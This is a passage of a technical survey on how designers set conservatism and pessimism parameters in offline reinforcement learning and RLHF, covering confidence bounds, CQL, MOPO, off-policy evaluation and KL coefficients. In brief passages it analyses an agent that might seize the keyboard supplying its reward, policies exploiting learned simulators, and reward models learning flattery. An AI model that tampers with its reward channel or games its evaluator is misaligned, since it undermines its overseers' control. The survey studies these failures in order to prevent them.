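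Experimenters usually also multiply the penalty by a number that works well. This undoes the calibration, because the width depends on the square root of a logarithm of δ, so a small change in width can change δ a lot. Halving the width in the two-option example raises the nominal δ from 0.05 to 0.8. The actual risk rises much less, since Hoeffding's inequality is loose. For an option with a true success rate of 0.5 and ten trials, the chance that the true rate falls below the bound rises from 0.1% to 5.5%. But anyone who shrinks the penalty has to find the risk some other way, because the formula no longer gives it.

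Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, analyze this practice with a multiplier α between 0 and 1. For any comparison policy, their bound on the loss is

(that policy's shortfall from the optimum) + (1 + α)u + (1 − α)u_max,

where u is the uncertainty about the comparison policy's value and u_max is the largest uncertainty about any policy. If the optimal policy has u = 0.1 and u_max is 0.8, the bound is 0.9 with no pessimism, 0.55 at α = ½ and 0.2 at α = 1.

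Buckman and colleagues say that the best α generally lies between the extremes. Their bound doesn't support this, because u can never exceed u_max, so raising α never makes the bound worse. The case for a smaller α has to rest on typical problems, where u_max overstates the danger. Finding the best α by experiment means trying policies out, which a designer with only a fixed dataset can't do. (The next section covers ways around this.)

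Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) warn in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that too much pessimism can be as damaging as too little, because it keeps a system from finding good policies. They trace the problem to subtracting a penalty at every step, which amounts to assuming that everything goes wrong at once, even if no single world that fits the data is that bad. Their method keeps all the value functions consistent with the data and judges a policy by the lowest starting value any of them gives it. For linear problems with few actions, this reduces the data needed by a factor proportional to the number of features.

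### From a confidence level to an ambiguity set

Xie and colleagues' collection of value functions is an ambiguity set. An interval of possible means is also an ambiguity set, and the lower confidence bound is its worst case. More general sets contain probability distributions. Designers center such a set on the observed distribution, choose a radius so that the set contains the true distribution with probability 1 − δ, and pick the action with the best worst-case outcome over the set.

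In the two-option example, if every trial is a success or a failure, KL divergence can define the set. A success rate p belongs to it if the divergence of the observed rate from p is at most

ln(2/δ)/n.

For the second option, this radius is 0.37 nats, and the lowest success rate in the set is 0.380. For the first option, the radius is 0.00037 nats and the lowest rate is 0.486. The choice is the same as before, but the second option's bound is slightly higher than Hoeffding's 0.371. When trials can have many outcomes, a set meant to contain the whole distribution needs a radius that grows roughly in proportion to the number of outcomes.

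The worst case has a dual form, which turns the search through a set into a penalty. Let P be the observed distribution of the reward r, and let the set contain every distribution Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. This reverses the order of the two distributions, which makes little difference when the set is small. The lowest mean reward in the set is the maximum over positive numbers τ of

−τ · ln E[exp(−r/τ)] − τρ,

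where the average is over P. For a small radius, this is approximately

mean − σ√(2ρ),

where σ is now the standard deviation of a single reward. If ρ = ln(2/δ)/n and σ takes its largest possible value, ½, the subtraction is exactly the Hoeffding width.

The number τ acts as a price per nat. Designers can fix this price and let an imaginary adversary decide how far to move the distribution. The result is then approximately

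mean − σ²/(2τ).

Doubling the standard deviation doubles the penalty if the radius of the ambiguity set is fixed, but quadruples it if the coefficient on the adversary's divergence is fixed, because the adversary then moves further where there is more uncertainty.

### Uncertain rewards in language-model training

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, apply the fixed-price version to reward models. In place of a single score, they assume a probability distribution over each reply's true reward, which might come from an ensemble of separately trained reward models. An adversary shifts this distribution downward and pays β per nat of KL divergence. If the distribution is normal with variance σ², the reward falls by exactly

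σ²/(2β).

For other distributions this is an approximation. This adversary changes rewards according to how uncertain they are, while the one Brekelmans and colleagues found in the ordinary KL penalty changes them according to how far the policy has moved.

The formula connects several ways of combining an ensemble's scores. When β is very large, the adjusted reward is the ensemble's average, and when β is close to zero, it is the lowest member's score. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average lies between these two. Other researchers had already done this, but they tuned the multiplier by hand.

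The approximation can fail at the small coefficients that developers use. Suppose that eight of ten reward models give a reply a score of 1 and two give it 0. At β = 1, the exact adjusted reward is 0.70 and the variance formula gives 0.71. At β = 0.1, the exact value is 0.16 but the formula gives −0.09, which is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula as a default for small ensembles, because a handful of models is too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 70%.

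Hahami and colleagues describe σ²/(2β) as a "principled default" because the KL coefficient sets the penalty, leaving nothing to tune. But the coefficient in the training objective limits how far the policy moves from the base policy, while the coefficient in the adversary's problem sets how strongly to guard against errors in the reward. They acknowledge that the two coefficients have different roles and say they make them equal "for simplicity". In general, the adversary's coefficient would be cβ, where c expresses how pessimistic the designers want to be. The derivation therefore determines the form of the penalty but not its size, because making the coefficients equal is just a choice of c = 1.

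When the two are equal, lowering β still makes training less cautious in the usual way, but it also makes the system more pessimistic about rewards. That might be sensible, since a policy that moves further from the base policy will run into more of the reward model's errors, but the derivation doesn't show that the two effects should balance.

A fixed β also doesn't correspond to a fixed confidence level. Suppose one reply has a mean reward of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. At β = 0.1, their adjusted rewards are 0.75 and 1.45, so the second reply ranks higher. The adversary lowers the first reply's mean by five standard deviations and the second's by only one.

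### Errors that the confidence level does not cover

The main objection to all these calibrations is that δ covers only bad luck in sampling. It is the probability that a bound fails when the model behind it is right, so it does not account for a model class that omits the truth. Even the two-option example assumes that trials are independent, conditions stay the same and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Allowing for a rare catastrophe makes the bound almost useless, as it does with the human ratings in Gillen's method for setting q. If the first option might cause a loss of 1,000 that is missing from the records, its lower bound falls from 0.486 to about −13.

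More data doesn't help with an error of this kind. If human raters consistently prefer flattery to accuracy, more of their comparisons make a reward model more certain of the wrong answer, and the penalty for uncertainty shrinks. An ensemble trained on those comparisons may agree exactly, and then σ is zero and no choice of β lowers the reward. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimate it uses.

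Ambiguity sets for transitions have a similar weakness. Cohen and Hutter observe that earlier robust methods assume approximate knowledge of what every action does in every state. To obtain that knowledge, an agent would have to experience the failures that the method should help it avoid.

One reply is to add an allowance for a wrong model. Jin and colleagues' general theorem requires only that Γ exceed the total error, whatever its source. If designers believe that their model is off by at most 0.01 per step, they can add 0.01 to every penalty, and over 20 steps the guaranteed loss rises by 0.4. This accounts for model error in the guarantee, but it doesn't make the system more careful, because subtracting the same amount from every action's estimated value doesn't change which action is best. To make the system more careful, designers need to know where the model is most likely to be wrong.

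Another reply is to use methods that don't need a correct model. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) starts from any predictor and uses past cases to build a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 95%. The system then takes the action whose worst result across the set is best. Suppose the set for a patient contains flu and pneumonia. One treatment is worth 10 for flu and 2 for pneumonia, and another is worth 7 and 6, so the rule picks the second. The actual result then has a 95% chance of being at least as good as the calculated worst case. Kiyani and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for someone who wants the highest such guarantee.

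The theorem holds for any predictor, though a poor one produces larger sets. But new cases must come from the same source as the past ones, and the 95% is an average over all cases. If 5% of patients have an unusual condition, the sets could be wrong for every one of them and still reach 95% overall. Similarly, the permitted 5% of errors could include every rare disaster.

### Pessimism over a very broad class of worlds

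Cohen and Hutter respond to the objection by making the model class so broad that it almost certainly includes the truth. One such class contains every world whose behavior a computer program could generate. The agent then plans for the worst of the world-models that together hold a chosen share of its belief.

The broad class also allows the agent to avoid disasters that nobody has described to it. For any event E that has never happened, the class contains a "doom" model that matches the real world exactly until E occurs and then gives zero reward forever. (Cohen and Hutter's theorem limits the class by computing time and memory, and requires that a program within those limits could recognize E.) Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the doom model from the truth, so the ratio between their probabilities never changes. If the agent's share of belief is large enough to include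 the doom model, every plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan, or defers to its mentor if every plan has a worst case of zero.

Let s be the share of belief that the agent covers, w the probability it initially gives to the true world, and c the doom model's probability as a fraction of the truth's. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

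(1 − s)/(c · w).

Designers would therefore need to know c as well as w to choose s from a tolerance for disaster. Cohen and Hutter reply that w matters less than it seems, because if the mentor acts alone for long enough at the start, the agent learns a lot about the real world and can come to give the truth a high probability.

That reply doesn't address c, which stays fixed until E happens. If a world-model's initial probability halves with each extra bit needed to describe it, and describing E takes 30 bits, then c is about one in a billion. Even if the agent is almost certain which world is the true one, keeping the probability of E below 1% would require an s that leaves out at most about one part in 100 billion of the agent's belief. Events that are harder to describe need a larger s, so designers have to decide in advance how complicated a disaster they want to prevent.

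Such an agent might be too cautious to be useful. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent would act on any pattern it was more than 99% sure of, and that people very often overlook patterns that certain. The safety calculation requires pessimism far above 99%, but confidence can grow quickly with evidence. Thirty-seven observations that each double the odds in favor of a pattern would multiply those odds by more than 100 billion, so the agent could rely on regularities it sees every day.

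The mentor helps the agent get past its initial caution. When the mentor does something new and no disaster follows, that outcome refutes every model that predicted zero reward from then on, and the agent can consider similar plans. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. They don't bound how long this takes, because an agent in an arbitrary world may fall into a trap it can't escape. They also have no practical way to compute the agent's choices for such a broad class of worlds.

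The broad class may offer some protection when the reward is a poor proxy. Suppose reward is whatever number someone enters at a keyboard in one world-model, and reflects how satisfied the operators are in another. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both would leave it alone, because seizing it would upset the operators and so lower the reward under the second model. Cohen and Hutter stress that this argument is informal and that the danger deserves more weight than the reassurance. The argument also works only if the second model is probable enough for the agent to consider it, and the agent's observations may never favor that model over the first.

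## Tuning conservatism in offline reinforcement learning without trying the policy out

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed record of past behavior, such as a hospital's treatment histories or a robot's earlier runs. The policy doesn't act until training is over, which makes the method attractive where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous. But this also makes it hard to choose a conservatism setting, because the usual procedure is to train policies with several values, run each one, and see which does best.

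Some caution is essential, because offline systems tend to overvalue actions that the records don't contain. Most of them learn a function Q(s, a), the future reward from taking action a in state s. Training moves each estimate toward

r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the state that followed and a′ is the action the new policy would take there. If nobody ever took a′ in that state, Q(s′, a′) is a guess, and the policy picks whichever action has the highest guess. As with the rarely tried options in the previous section, the highest guess is usually too high, and here the error also spreads to every state that leads to s′. An agent that could act would try the action and discover the mistake.

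The effect can be drastic. D4RL, a standard benchmark, contains records of simulated robots and scores policies so that random behavior gets about 0 and an expert about 100. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm scored −1.9 when given an expert's records of HalfCheetah, a running robot, while plain imitation scored 107.

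### Three coefficients and what they multiply

**Conservative Q-learning (CQL)**, which that paper introduced, lowers the values of actions that look good and raises those of recorded actions. It minimizes

α · (E_μ[Q] − E_data[Q]) + ½ · (average squared prediction error),

where μ is a distribution that favors actions with high estimated values. In a simplified case where μ is the new policy π and the system stores a separate value for every state and action, each update subtracts

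α · [π(a)/π₀(a) − 1]

from an action's value. Here π₀ is the base policy, the behavior that produced the records. If the base policy takes an action 10% of the time and the new policy takes it 50% of the time, its value falls by 4α. Averaged over the new policy's actions, the subtraction is α times the chi-squared divergence, so CQL is a relative of the chi-squared penalties that Huang and colleagues used for language models.

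Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that the estimated value of a policy is a lower bound on its true value if α is large enough. The required α shrinks as the number of records grows. It also depends on the range of rewards, the horizon and a constant that reflects how variable the task is, so designers can't determine it from the data alone.

**MOPO**, from Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, uses the records to learn a simulator and trains the policy inside it. The reward in the simulator is

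r − λu,

where u estimates the simulator's error for the current state and action. (This λ has nothing to do with an impact weight.) If u really is an upper limit on the error, theory gives λ = γ · r_max/(1 − γ), which is 99 when rewards go up to 1 and γ is 0.99. In practice, u is the largest standard deviation that any of several neural networks predicts. That isn't a proven limit and has different units, so Yu, Thomas and colleagues leave λ to the user.

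**TD3+BC** adds imitation to a standard algorithm called TD3. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, have the policy maximize

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², with λ = α/(average size of Q),

where a is the recorded action. The imitation term always has a weight of 1, so a larger α makes the policy less cautious. Dividing by the average size of Q means that multiplying every reward by 10 changes nothing. As with the scale term in attainable utility preservation, though, adding a constant to every reward does shift the balance.

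| Method | Setting | What it multiplies | Effect of a larger value | Values in the original experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | α | Gap between the values of favored and recorded actions | More caution | 0.5 to 5, or self-adjusting |
| MOPO | λ | Estimated error of the learned simulator | More caution | 0.5 to 5 |
| TD3+BC | α | Estimated value, scaled to a standard size | Less caution | 2.5 |

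### How much the scores move

The effect of these settings varies greatly from task to task. Fujimoto and Gu found practically no difference between α = 2 and α = 3 in TD3+BC, and at α = 1 or α = 4 scores fell on only some tasks. Without the imitation term, the algorithm did badly on nearly every dataset except some that recorded random behavior.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues compared MOPO's usual penalty with no penalty and with a penalty based on the simulator's true error, which designers would not normally know. In two of the tasks, the robot had to do something new: jump when the records showed running, or run at a 30-degree angle when they showed running straight ahead. The table shows average total reward.

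| Task | Usual penalty | No penalty | True error as penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, running | 6,406 | 6,409 | 6,984 |
| Walker, walking | 1,916 | 1,421 | not available |
| HalfCheetah, jumping | 4,017 | −981 | 3,819 |
| Ant, running at an angle | 2,531 | 19 | not available |

The penalty made no difference in the ordinary running task but was necessary in the new tasks, where the policy had to go beyond the recorded data. A designer who tested λ only on ordinary running would conclude that it hardly mattered.

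With CQL, the largest differences came in mazes that a simulated ant had to cross. In a medium-sized maze, a fixed α of 5 earned 21% of the maximum reward, while a version that adjusted α during training earned 53%. That version raises α while the gap between favored and recorded actions is above a threshold τ and lowers it toward zero otherwise. As with the controllers for KL divergence, designers still have to choose a budget, here τ, in place of the coefficient.

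Kumar, Zhou and colleagues chose τ without running any policies, by checking whether the estimated values were plausible. A τ of 2 sometimes drove α into the millions and the values down to about minus one million. On records of human demonstrations, a τ of 10 sometimes let the values climb above one million, while a τ of 5 prevented this. The check catches only absurd errors, so it would miss an estimate that is 20% too high.

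Many published settings came from running policies in the benchmark's simulator. The MOPO team tried values of 1 and 5 for both λ and the length of simulated runs, and for most datasets reported the best final performance. Even with this tuning, MOPO scored only 24 on a hopping-robot dataset that included many expert runs, where imitation scored 112. Fujimoto and Gu note that neither the CQL paper nor a similar one mentions using separate data for tuning and testing. They assume that both teams made some implementation choices with the test tasks in mind.

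### Estimating a policy's value from the records

Designers who can't run a policy can try to estimate its value from recorded episodes of the base policy, which researchers call off-policy evaluation. The classic method, *importance weighting*, multiplies each episode's total reward by the density ratios of all its actions, so an episode that the new policy would produce twice as often counts double. The average of these weighted rewards is correct in expectation if the base policy's probabilities are known and the base policy sometimes takes every action that the new policy might take.

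However, the ratios multiply across steps. Suppose the base policy chooses evenly between two actions and the new policy favors one of them 75% to 25%. Each step then has a ratio of 1.5 or 0.5. After 20 steps, an episode's weight can reach about 3,300, and a few episodes dominate the average. A thousand episodes then provide roughly as much information as 12 from the new policy itself. For episodes of 100 steps, the information falls by a factor of about 5 billion.

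*Fitted Q evaluation* avoids the weights. It holds the finished policy fixed and trains a new Q function on the records, using the update given at the start of this section. It then estimates the policy's performance by averaging the new function's values for the policy's actions in the recorded starting states. Because the policy is fixed, it can't shift toward actions whose values the new function overestimates. But the calculation still needs values for a′, the action the policy would take next, even when the records contain nothing like it.

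*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) reports an early test of this approach. The researchers trained 256 policies for each of a range of simulated tasks, using three algorithms: plain imitation, a cautious method that imitates the better recorded actions, and D4PG, which has no restraint. They ranked the policies using only the records, then ran each one for 100 episodes to learn its true value.

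The value estimates left over from training were nearly all too high, and those for D4PG were the worst. On the simulated humanoid tasks, the D4PG policies had the highest estimates but performed worst. Fitted Q evaluation greatly reduced the overestimation. Its ranking of the policies from the two cautious algorithms had a correlation above 0.9 with the true ranking on most tasks. But it still overrated D4PG on the humanoid tasks, and the correlation across all three algorithms remained low there.

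Paine and colleagues conclude that designers can select settings offline if they use cautious algorithms. This helps designers choose settings such as network size or learning rate, but it helps much less with choosing how cautious to be, because that comparison includes the incautious policies that the evaluator overrates.

#### Why the problem is circular

A less cautious policy takes more actions that are rare or missing in the records, where an evaluator trained on those records is also least reliable. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate then repeats the mistake that caution was meant to prevent. Suppose a cautious policy is worth 50 and the evaluator estimates this almost exactly, while a reckless policy is worth 20 and its estimate has a standard error of 40. The reckless policy gets the higher estimate 23% of the time. If the designers consider ten such reckless policies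 with independent errors, at least one gets a higher estimate than the cautious policy 92% of the time, so comparing more policies makes a bad choice more likely. Real evaluators may do worse, since the errors in Paine and colleagues' study were mostly overestimates.

The evaluator also has settings to choose. Paine and colleagues found that fitted Q evaluation was fairly insensitive to how long it was trained, but they called choosing its other settings an open problem.

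### Reading the training curves

Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that designers don't need an accurate estimate of a policy's value to improve it. They propose watching how CQL behaves during training:

- If the average value of recorded actions rises and then falls, CQL is pushing values down too hard. The designers should use the version of the policy from around the peak or simplify the network. If the decline persists, they should lower α.
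- If prediction errors or the gap that α multiplies stay large, the network may be too small. The designers should enlarge it, and if the gap still doesn't shrink, they should raise α.

They can judge what counts as a large error from the task. In one simulation, the prediction error was 1 to 2 per step over 30 steps, which implied errors of 30 to 60 in the estimated values, when no policy could earn more than 30.

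The team tested the procedure on real robots. One robot arm learned to pick up an object and place it on a tray from 200 recorded attempts, and its values rose and then fell. The version the procedure selected succeeded in 7 of 9 trials, while later versions succeeded in 4, 4 and 2. Another arm learned to put a lid on a pot and to open a drawer, from 100 demonstrations of each. It failed all 24 trials at first, but succeeded in 17 after the team enlarged the network in response to the diagnostics.

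These results support the advice on when to stop training and how large a network to use, though there were few trials. They hardly test the advice on α, because the team kept α at 1, a value from earlier work, throughout the main experiments and varied it only in simulation. The diagnostics also don't apply to TD3+BC, whose imitation term affects the policy but not its estimated values.

### Checking the uncertainty estimate

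A method like MOPO depends on λ and on how well u tracks the simulator's real errors. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six versions of u. In one test, they trained simulators on one set of records and checked them on other recorded behavior. In a harder test, they trained policies without a penalty, picked those whose simulated success most exceeded their real success, and replayed their actions in the real environment. The table gives the rank correlation between u and the true error for four of the six.

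| Version of u | HalfCheetah: recorded behavior | HalfCheetah: exploiting policies | Hopper: recorded behavior | Hopper: exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement between two networks | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the log-likelihood | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

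For HalfCheetah, even the best measures became much less accurate for policies that exploited the simulator, which are the policies the penalty has to prevent. For Hopper, they stayed about as accurate. A designer who has only recorded data can approximate the easier test by holding back some of it, but the harder test requires the real environment.

Lu and colleagues also beat an earlier method by 43% with a single value of λ for all tasks, even though the earlier team had searched for good settings. A better measure of uncertainty and longer simulated runs may therefore matter more than fine-tuning λ. But the result comes from a few simulated robots, and the same value might not suit other kinds of tasks.

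### Guarantees relative to the base policy

Designers can avoid this circularity if they judge each policy by a lower bound on its value instead of a best estimate. Thomas and colleagues (2015) call this *high-confidence policy improvement*. Their method uses one part of the records to find a promising policy and the rest to calculate a lower bound on that policy's value, with importance weighting. The designers adopt the new policy only if the bound is above a required level, such as the base policy's performance. The probability of adopting a policy that falls below the required level is at most δ.

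This calibration is principled but needs a lot of data. In the 20-step example with weights up to 3,300, if total reward lies between 0 and 1, a Hoeffding bound would need about 1.7 billion episodes to get within 0.1 of the true value at δ = 0.05. Thomas and colleagues reduce this number by capping large weights. When rewards aren't negative, capping can only lower the estimate, so the lower bound remains valid. Treating the average as normally distributed would cut the requirement to at most about 23,000 episodes, but the true error rate could then exceed δ. It could also exceed δ if designers kept testing new policies on the same records until one passed.

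Laroche and colleagues (2019) proposed safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which counts how often each action occurs in each state. If an action's count is below a threshold, the new policy must take it with the same probability as the base policy, and can optimize only over the other actions. Suppose the base policy visited a state 1,000 times and took action A 690 times, B 300 times and C 10 times. With a threshold of 50, the new policy keeps C at 1% and can give the other 99% to whichever of A and B looks better.

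The threshold sets how conservative the policy is. At zero the policy maximizes its estimates, and at a very high value it copies the base policy. A theorem connects the threshold to the largest likely shortfall from the base policy. According to Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, this shortfall grows with the square of the horizon and shrinks with the square root of the counts, so keeping the same guarantee over twice the horizon takes 16 times as many records of each action. Counting also works only if the same states recur, which they almost never do for a robot that sees through a camera.

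Both guarantees compare the new policy with the base policy, using the recorded reward, so they are only as good as those two.

### Tuning in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems still have these coefficients. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty to real robots, and the user again has to set λ. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead try to make excessive caution less harmful. Their version of CQL learns from several recorded steps at a time, which keeps its estimates closer to the base policy's true values. They report that it does at least as well as the base policy and consistently beats single-step methods on D4RL.

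Benchmark scores remain a poor guide to what designers could achieve without a simulator. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) points out that many papers still tune their settings separately for each dataset, which makes the results too optimistic. It instead takes one configuration for each family of tasks from earlier methods. But the setting that controls how strongly the policy favors high-value actions is 0.5 for kitchen tasks, 3 for running robots and 10 for mazes, so someone with a new task would have a twentyfold range to choose from.

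Some applied researchers select policies from records alone. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when buses should wait at stops to stay evenly spaced, follows Paine and colleagues' procedure but ranks policies by the value estimates from training. Paine and colleagues had found those estimates less reliable than fitted Q evaluation. Researchers now also study how to choose the evaluator, as in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026).

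*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) instead considers an agent that keeps learning after deployment. The method builds a simulator from the records, lets the agent learn in it under each candidate setting, and keeps the setting that works best. The simulator only has to rank the settings correctly, but it may rank them wrongly if some lead the agent into situations that the records don't cover.

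*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains many policies offline with different algorithms and settings and predicts how well each would do after further training. It then continues training in the real environment with the policy whose predicted performance has the highest *upper* confidence bound, and switches to another if that policy does worse than expected. This collects the missing data, but designers can use the method only if they can tolerate a bad policy acting for a while.

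## Settings that change with the state or with experience

A conservatism setting is usually the same in every situation, which can make a system too cautious in familiar situations and too bold in unfamiliar ones. Suppose an AI assistant handles a company's mail. It can act on a message or leave it for a person, and leaving it is the baseline. Acting on any message has an impact penalty of 1. The assistant estimates, based on thousands of records, that paying a routine invoice gains 0.4 over leaving it. It estimates that answering a legal threat gains 0.6, but it has records of only a few such letters, and the true gain is −1.

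The assistant acts on a message whenever the impact weight λ is below the estimated gain. It handles both messages when λ is below 0.4 and neither when λ is above 0.6. Between those values, it answers the legal threat and leaves the invoice, when it should do the opposite. No value of λ gives the right result, because the assistant overestimates the gain from the unfamiliar action, answering the legal threat.

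Designers can make the penalty depend on local uncertainty instead. If the standard error is 0.05 for the invoice and 0.5 for the legal threat, and the assistant subtracts κ times the standard error, any κ between 1.2 and 8 gives the right choice in both cases. The designers still have to choose κ, but they have much more room for error. They can also keep a single λ, raising it after the system causes harm and lowering it after harmless steps.

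### Learning values for every confidence level

Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train one system for all pessimism levels at once. Its value function takes δ as an extra input. Q(s, a, δ) is meant to be the highest number that the action's true value exceeds with probability 1 − δ. Each training update picks a δ at random and subtracts a penalty of the form

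α · √[ln(1/δ)/n(s, a)],

where n(s, a) is the number of times the action occurs in that state in the records. As with the earlier confidence bounds, the counts matter more than δ: having 10 records instead of 10,000 multiplies the penalty by 32.

The system chooses δ after training. As it acts, it compares the rewards and states it encounters with what the value function predicted at each δ, and favors the levels whose predictions were most accurate. (The printed formula gives more weight to larger errors, presumably by mistake.) The method is therefore partly a feedback method too, although at any moment the same δ applies in every state.

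The multiplier α also still has to be chosen, because the theorem establishes that the values are valid lower bounds for some α without giving a number. The counts are also hard to obtain when the state is an image. Hong and colleagues could estimate how familiar a state was, but they couldn't reliably distinguish recorded actions from unrecorded ones in the same state. For video games, they therefore count only states and use the penalty from CQL to keep the values of unfamiliar actions low.

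The first test of the method was in a small gridworld with lava. In the records, the agent slipped in an unintended direction 30% of the time, but in the test it slipped only 15% of the time, which made a shorter, riskier path worthwhile. With α at 0.2 or more, CQL was too cautious. The new method became less cautious over ten attempts and found the shorter path. This test favors an agent that becomes bolder, and it doesn't show how fast the agent would become more careful in a world more dangerous than its records.

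The larger test used 17 Atari games and records from the training of an earlier game-playing system. The table shows typical scores, scaled so that random play gets 0 and a standard system gets 100. REM, another offline method, uses an ensemble of value estimates.

| Records | REM | CQL | New method, fixed δ | New method, adaptive δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 16.5 | 56.9 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
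| Random 5% | 60.2 | 105.7 | 105.9 | 110.1 |
| First 10% | 73.8 | 65.8 | 64.7 | 77.8 |

With a fixed δ, the method did about as well as CQL, so the improvement came from adapting δ. The improvement was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores on the random samples, but it was clear on the first 10% of the records, which come from early, less skillful play. REM also did well on those early records.

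### Sampling pessimistic worlds

A penalty like MOPO's, which grows with the uncertainty of a learned simulator, discourages an action whenever the simulator can't predict exactly what will happen next, even if all the likely outcomes are equally good. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (Guo, Shao and Geng, 2022) avoids this by comparing the value of each outcome.

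The system keeps a probability distribution over models of how the environment responds to each action. To evaluate an action, it draws N models from this distribution, ranks them by the future reward they imply, and uses the reward from the k-th worst. Suppose an action is worth 10 under 95% of the models and 0 under the rest. Its average value is 9.5, but its value under the worst of ten sampled models averages 6.0. The system would therefore prefer an action worth 8 under every model, however much the models disagree about other details.

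Guo and colleagues prove that this procedure is equivalent to planning with a reweighted belief. The weight is greatest for models at the (k − 1)/(N − 1) quantile, so with N = 10 and k = 2 the system concentrates on models about a ninth of the way up from the worst. Increasing N makes the system more cautious, and increasing k makes it less cautious. The designers have to choose both numbers, and they can't derive either one from how much harm they are willing to tolerate.

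Taking the worst of N models works like best-of-n sampling in reverse, so it can make a bad model at most N times as likely as it is under the original belief. If a real danger has a probability of one in a million under that belief at some step, N = 10 raises it to at most ten in a million. The method protects against dangers whose probability is slightly underestimated, but not against those whose estimated probability is close to zero.

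Without separate tuning for each task, the method clearly beat earlier methods in 9 of 18 D4RL settings and was competitive in the others. This is some evidence that N and k transfer between tasks better than a penalty weight does, at least among simulated robots.

### Separate KL coefficients for prompts and tokens

Language-model researchers also vary the KL coefficient from place to place, but often to speed up learning. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, weaken the penalty wherever the original model was unsure what to write. They multiply each token's penalty by

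(1 − H/H_max)ᵇ,

where H is the entropy of the original model's prediction and H_max is the largest entropy possible. With b = 10, a token that the original model predicted with a certainty of 0.99 on this scale keeps 90% of its penalty, while one with a certainty of 0.5 keeps only 0.1%. The exponent b and an overall coefficient both remain to be chosen.

One experiment compared the weighted penalty with the ordinary one on a small GPT-2 model that had learned to add numbers of up to seven digits and then practiced on eight. Most of the model's mistakes came at a few points where it treated a number as shorter than it was. Under the ordinary penalty, it often returned to its old probabilities at these points. The weighted penalty let it keep the corrections, and its accuracy was much higher.

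This penalty loosens where the original model is uncertain, whereas a pessimistic system becomes more cautious where the reward is uncertain. In the addition task, the reward was exact, and the original model was uncertain where it had something to learn. But an unusual prompt can raise both kinds of uncertainty at once. If the reward is a faulty model, loosening the penalty on such prompts lets the policy move furthest from the original model where the reward is least reliable. Vassoyan and colleagues also acknowledge that their penalty doesn't address overconfidence in the original model.

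Researchers also vary the KL coefficient for other purposes. To shorten a model's reasoning, *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) keeps the usual coefficient on essential tokens and sets it to zero on redundant ones once the reasoning exceeds a length limit. *Se-DPO* (2026) gives each token its own coefficient in DPO and focuses mainly on how to divide a KL budget among the tokens.

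In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) choose the KL penalty coefficient, β, for each pair of replies in DPO. Their method estimates how strongly the model would favor the preferred reply if β were slightly smaller or slightly larger. It uses the smaller or larger value for that pair if doing so would separate the replies better. The average β over each batch becomes the starting value for the next. With 1% steps, β halves in 70 updates if it is lowered for every pair.

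The method outperformed most variants of DPO on chatbot benchmarks. But the designers choose the starting β and the step size. The test also doesn't check whether the preferred reply is actually better, so if raters chose flattery, the method may loosen the penalty because that helps the model learn to flatter.

A more direct defense against overoptimization is to lower uncertain rewards and leave β unchanged. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) does this for each reply, much like the variance penalty that Hahami and colleagues derived. The paper's method measures uncertainty by comparison with the rewards of recently sampled replies, so slow drift in the policy could change what counts as uncertain. A global β still controls the distance from the base policy.

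### Adjusting caution after each loss

Feedback methods don't need an estimate of uncertainty. In Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, a system acts, observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and updates its setting by

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − ε),

where ε is the target for the average loss and η is the step size. (The sign here assumes that a larger λ is more cautious.) With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless steps cancel one harmful step, which is how the rate settles at one in ten.

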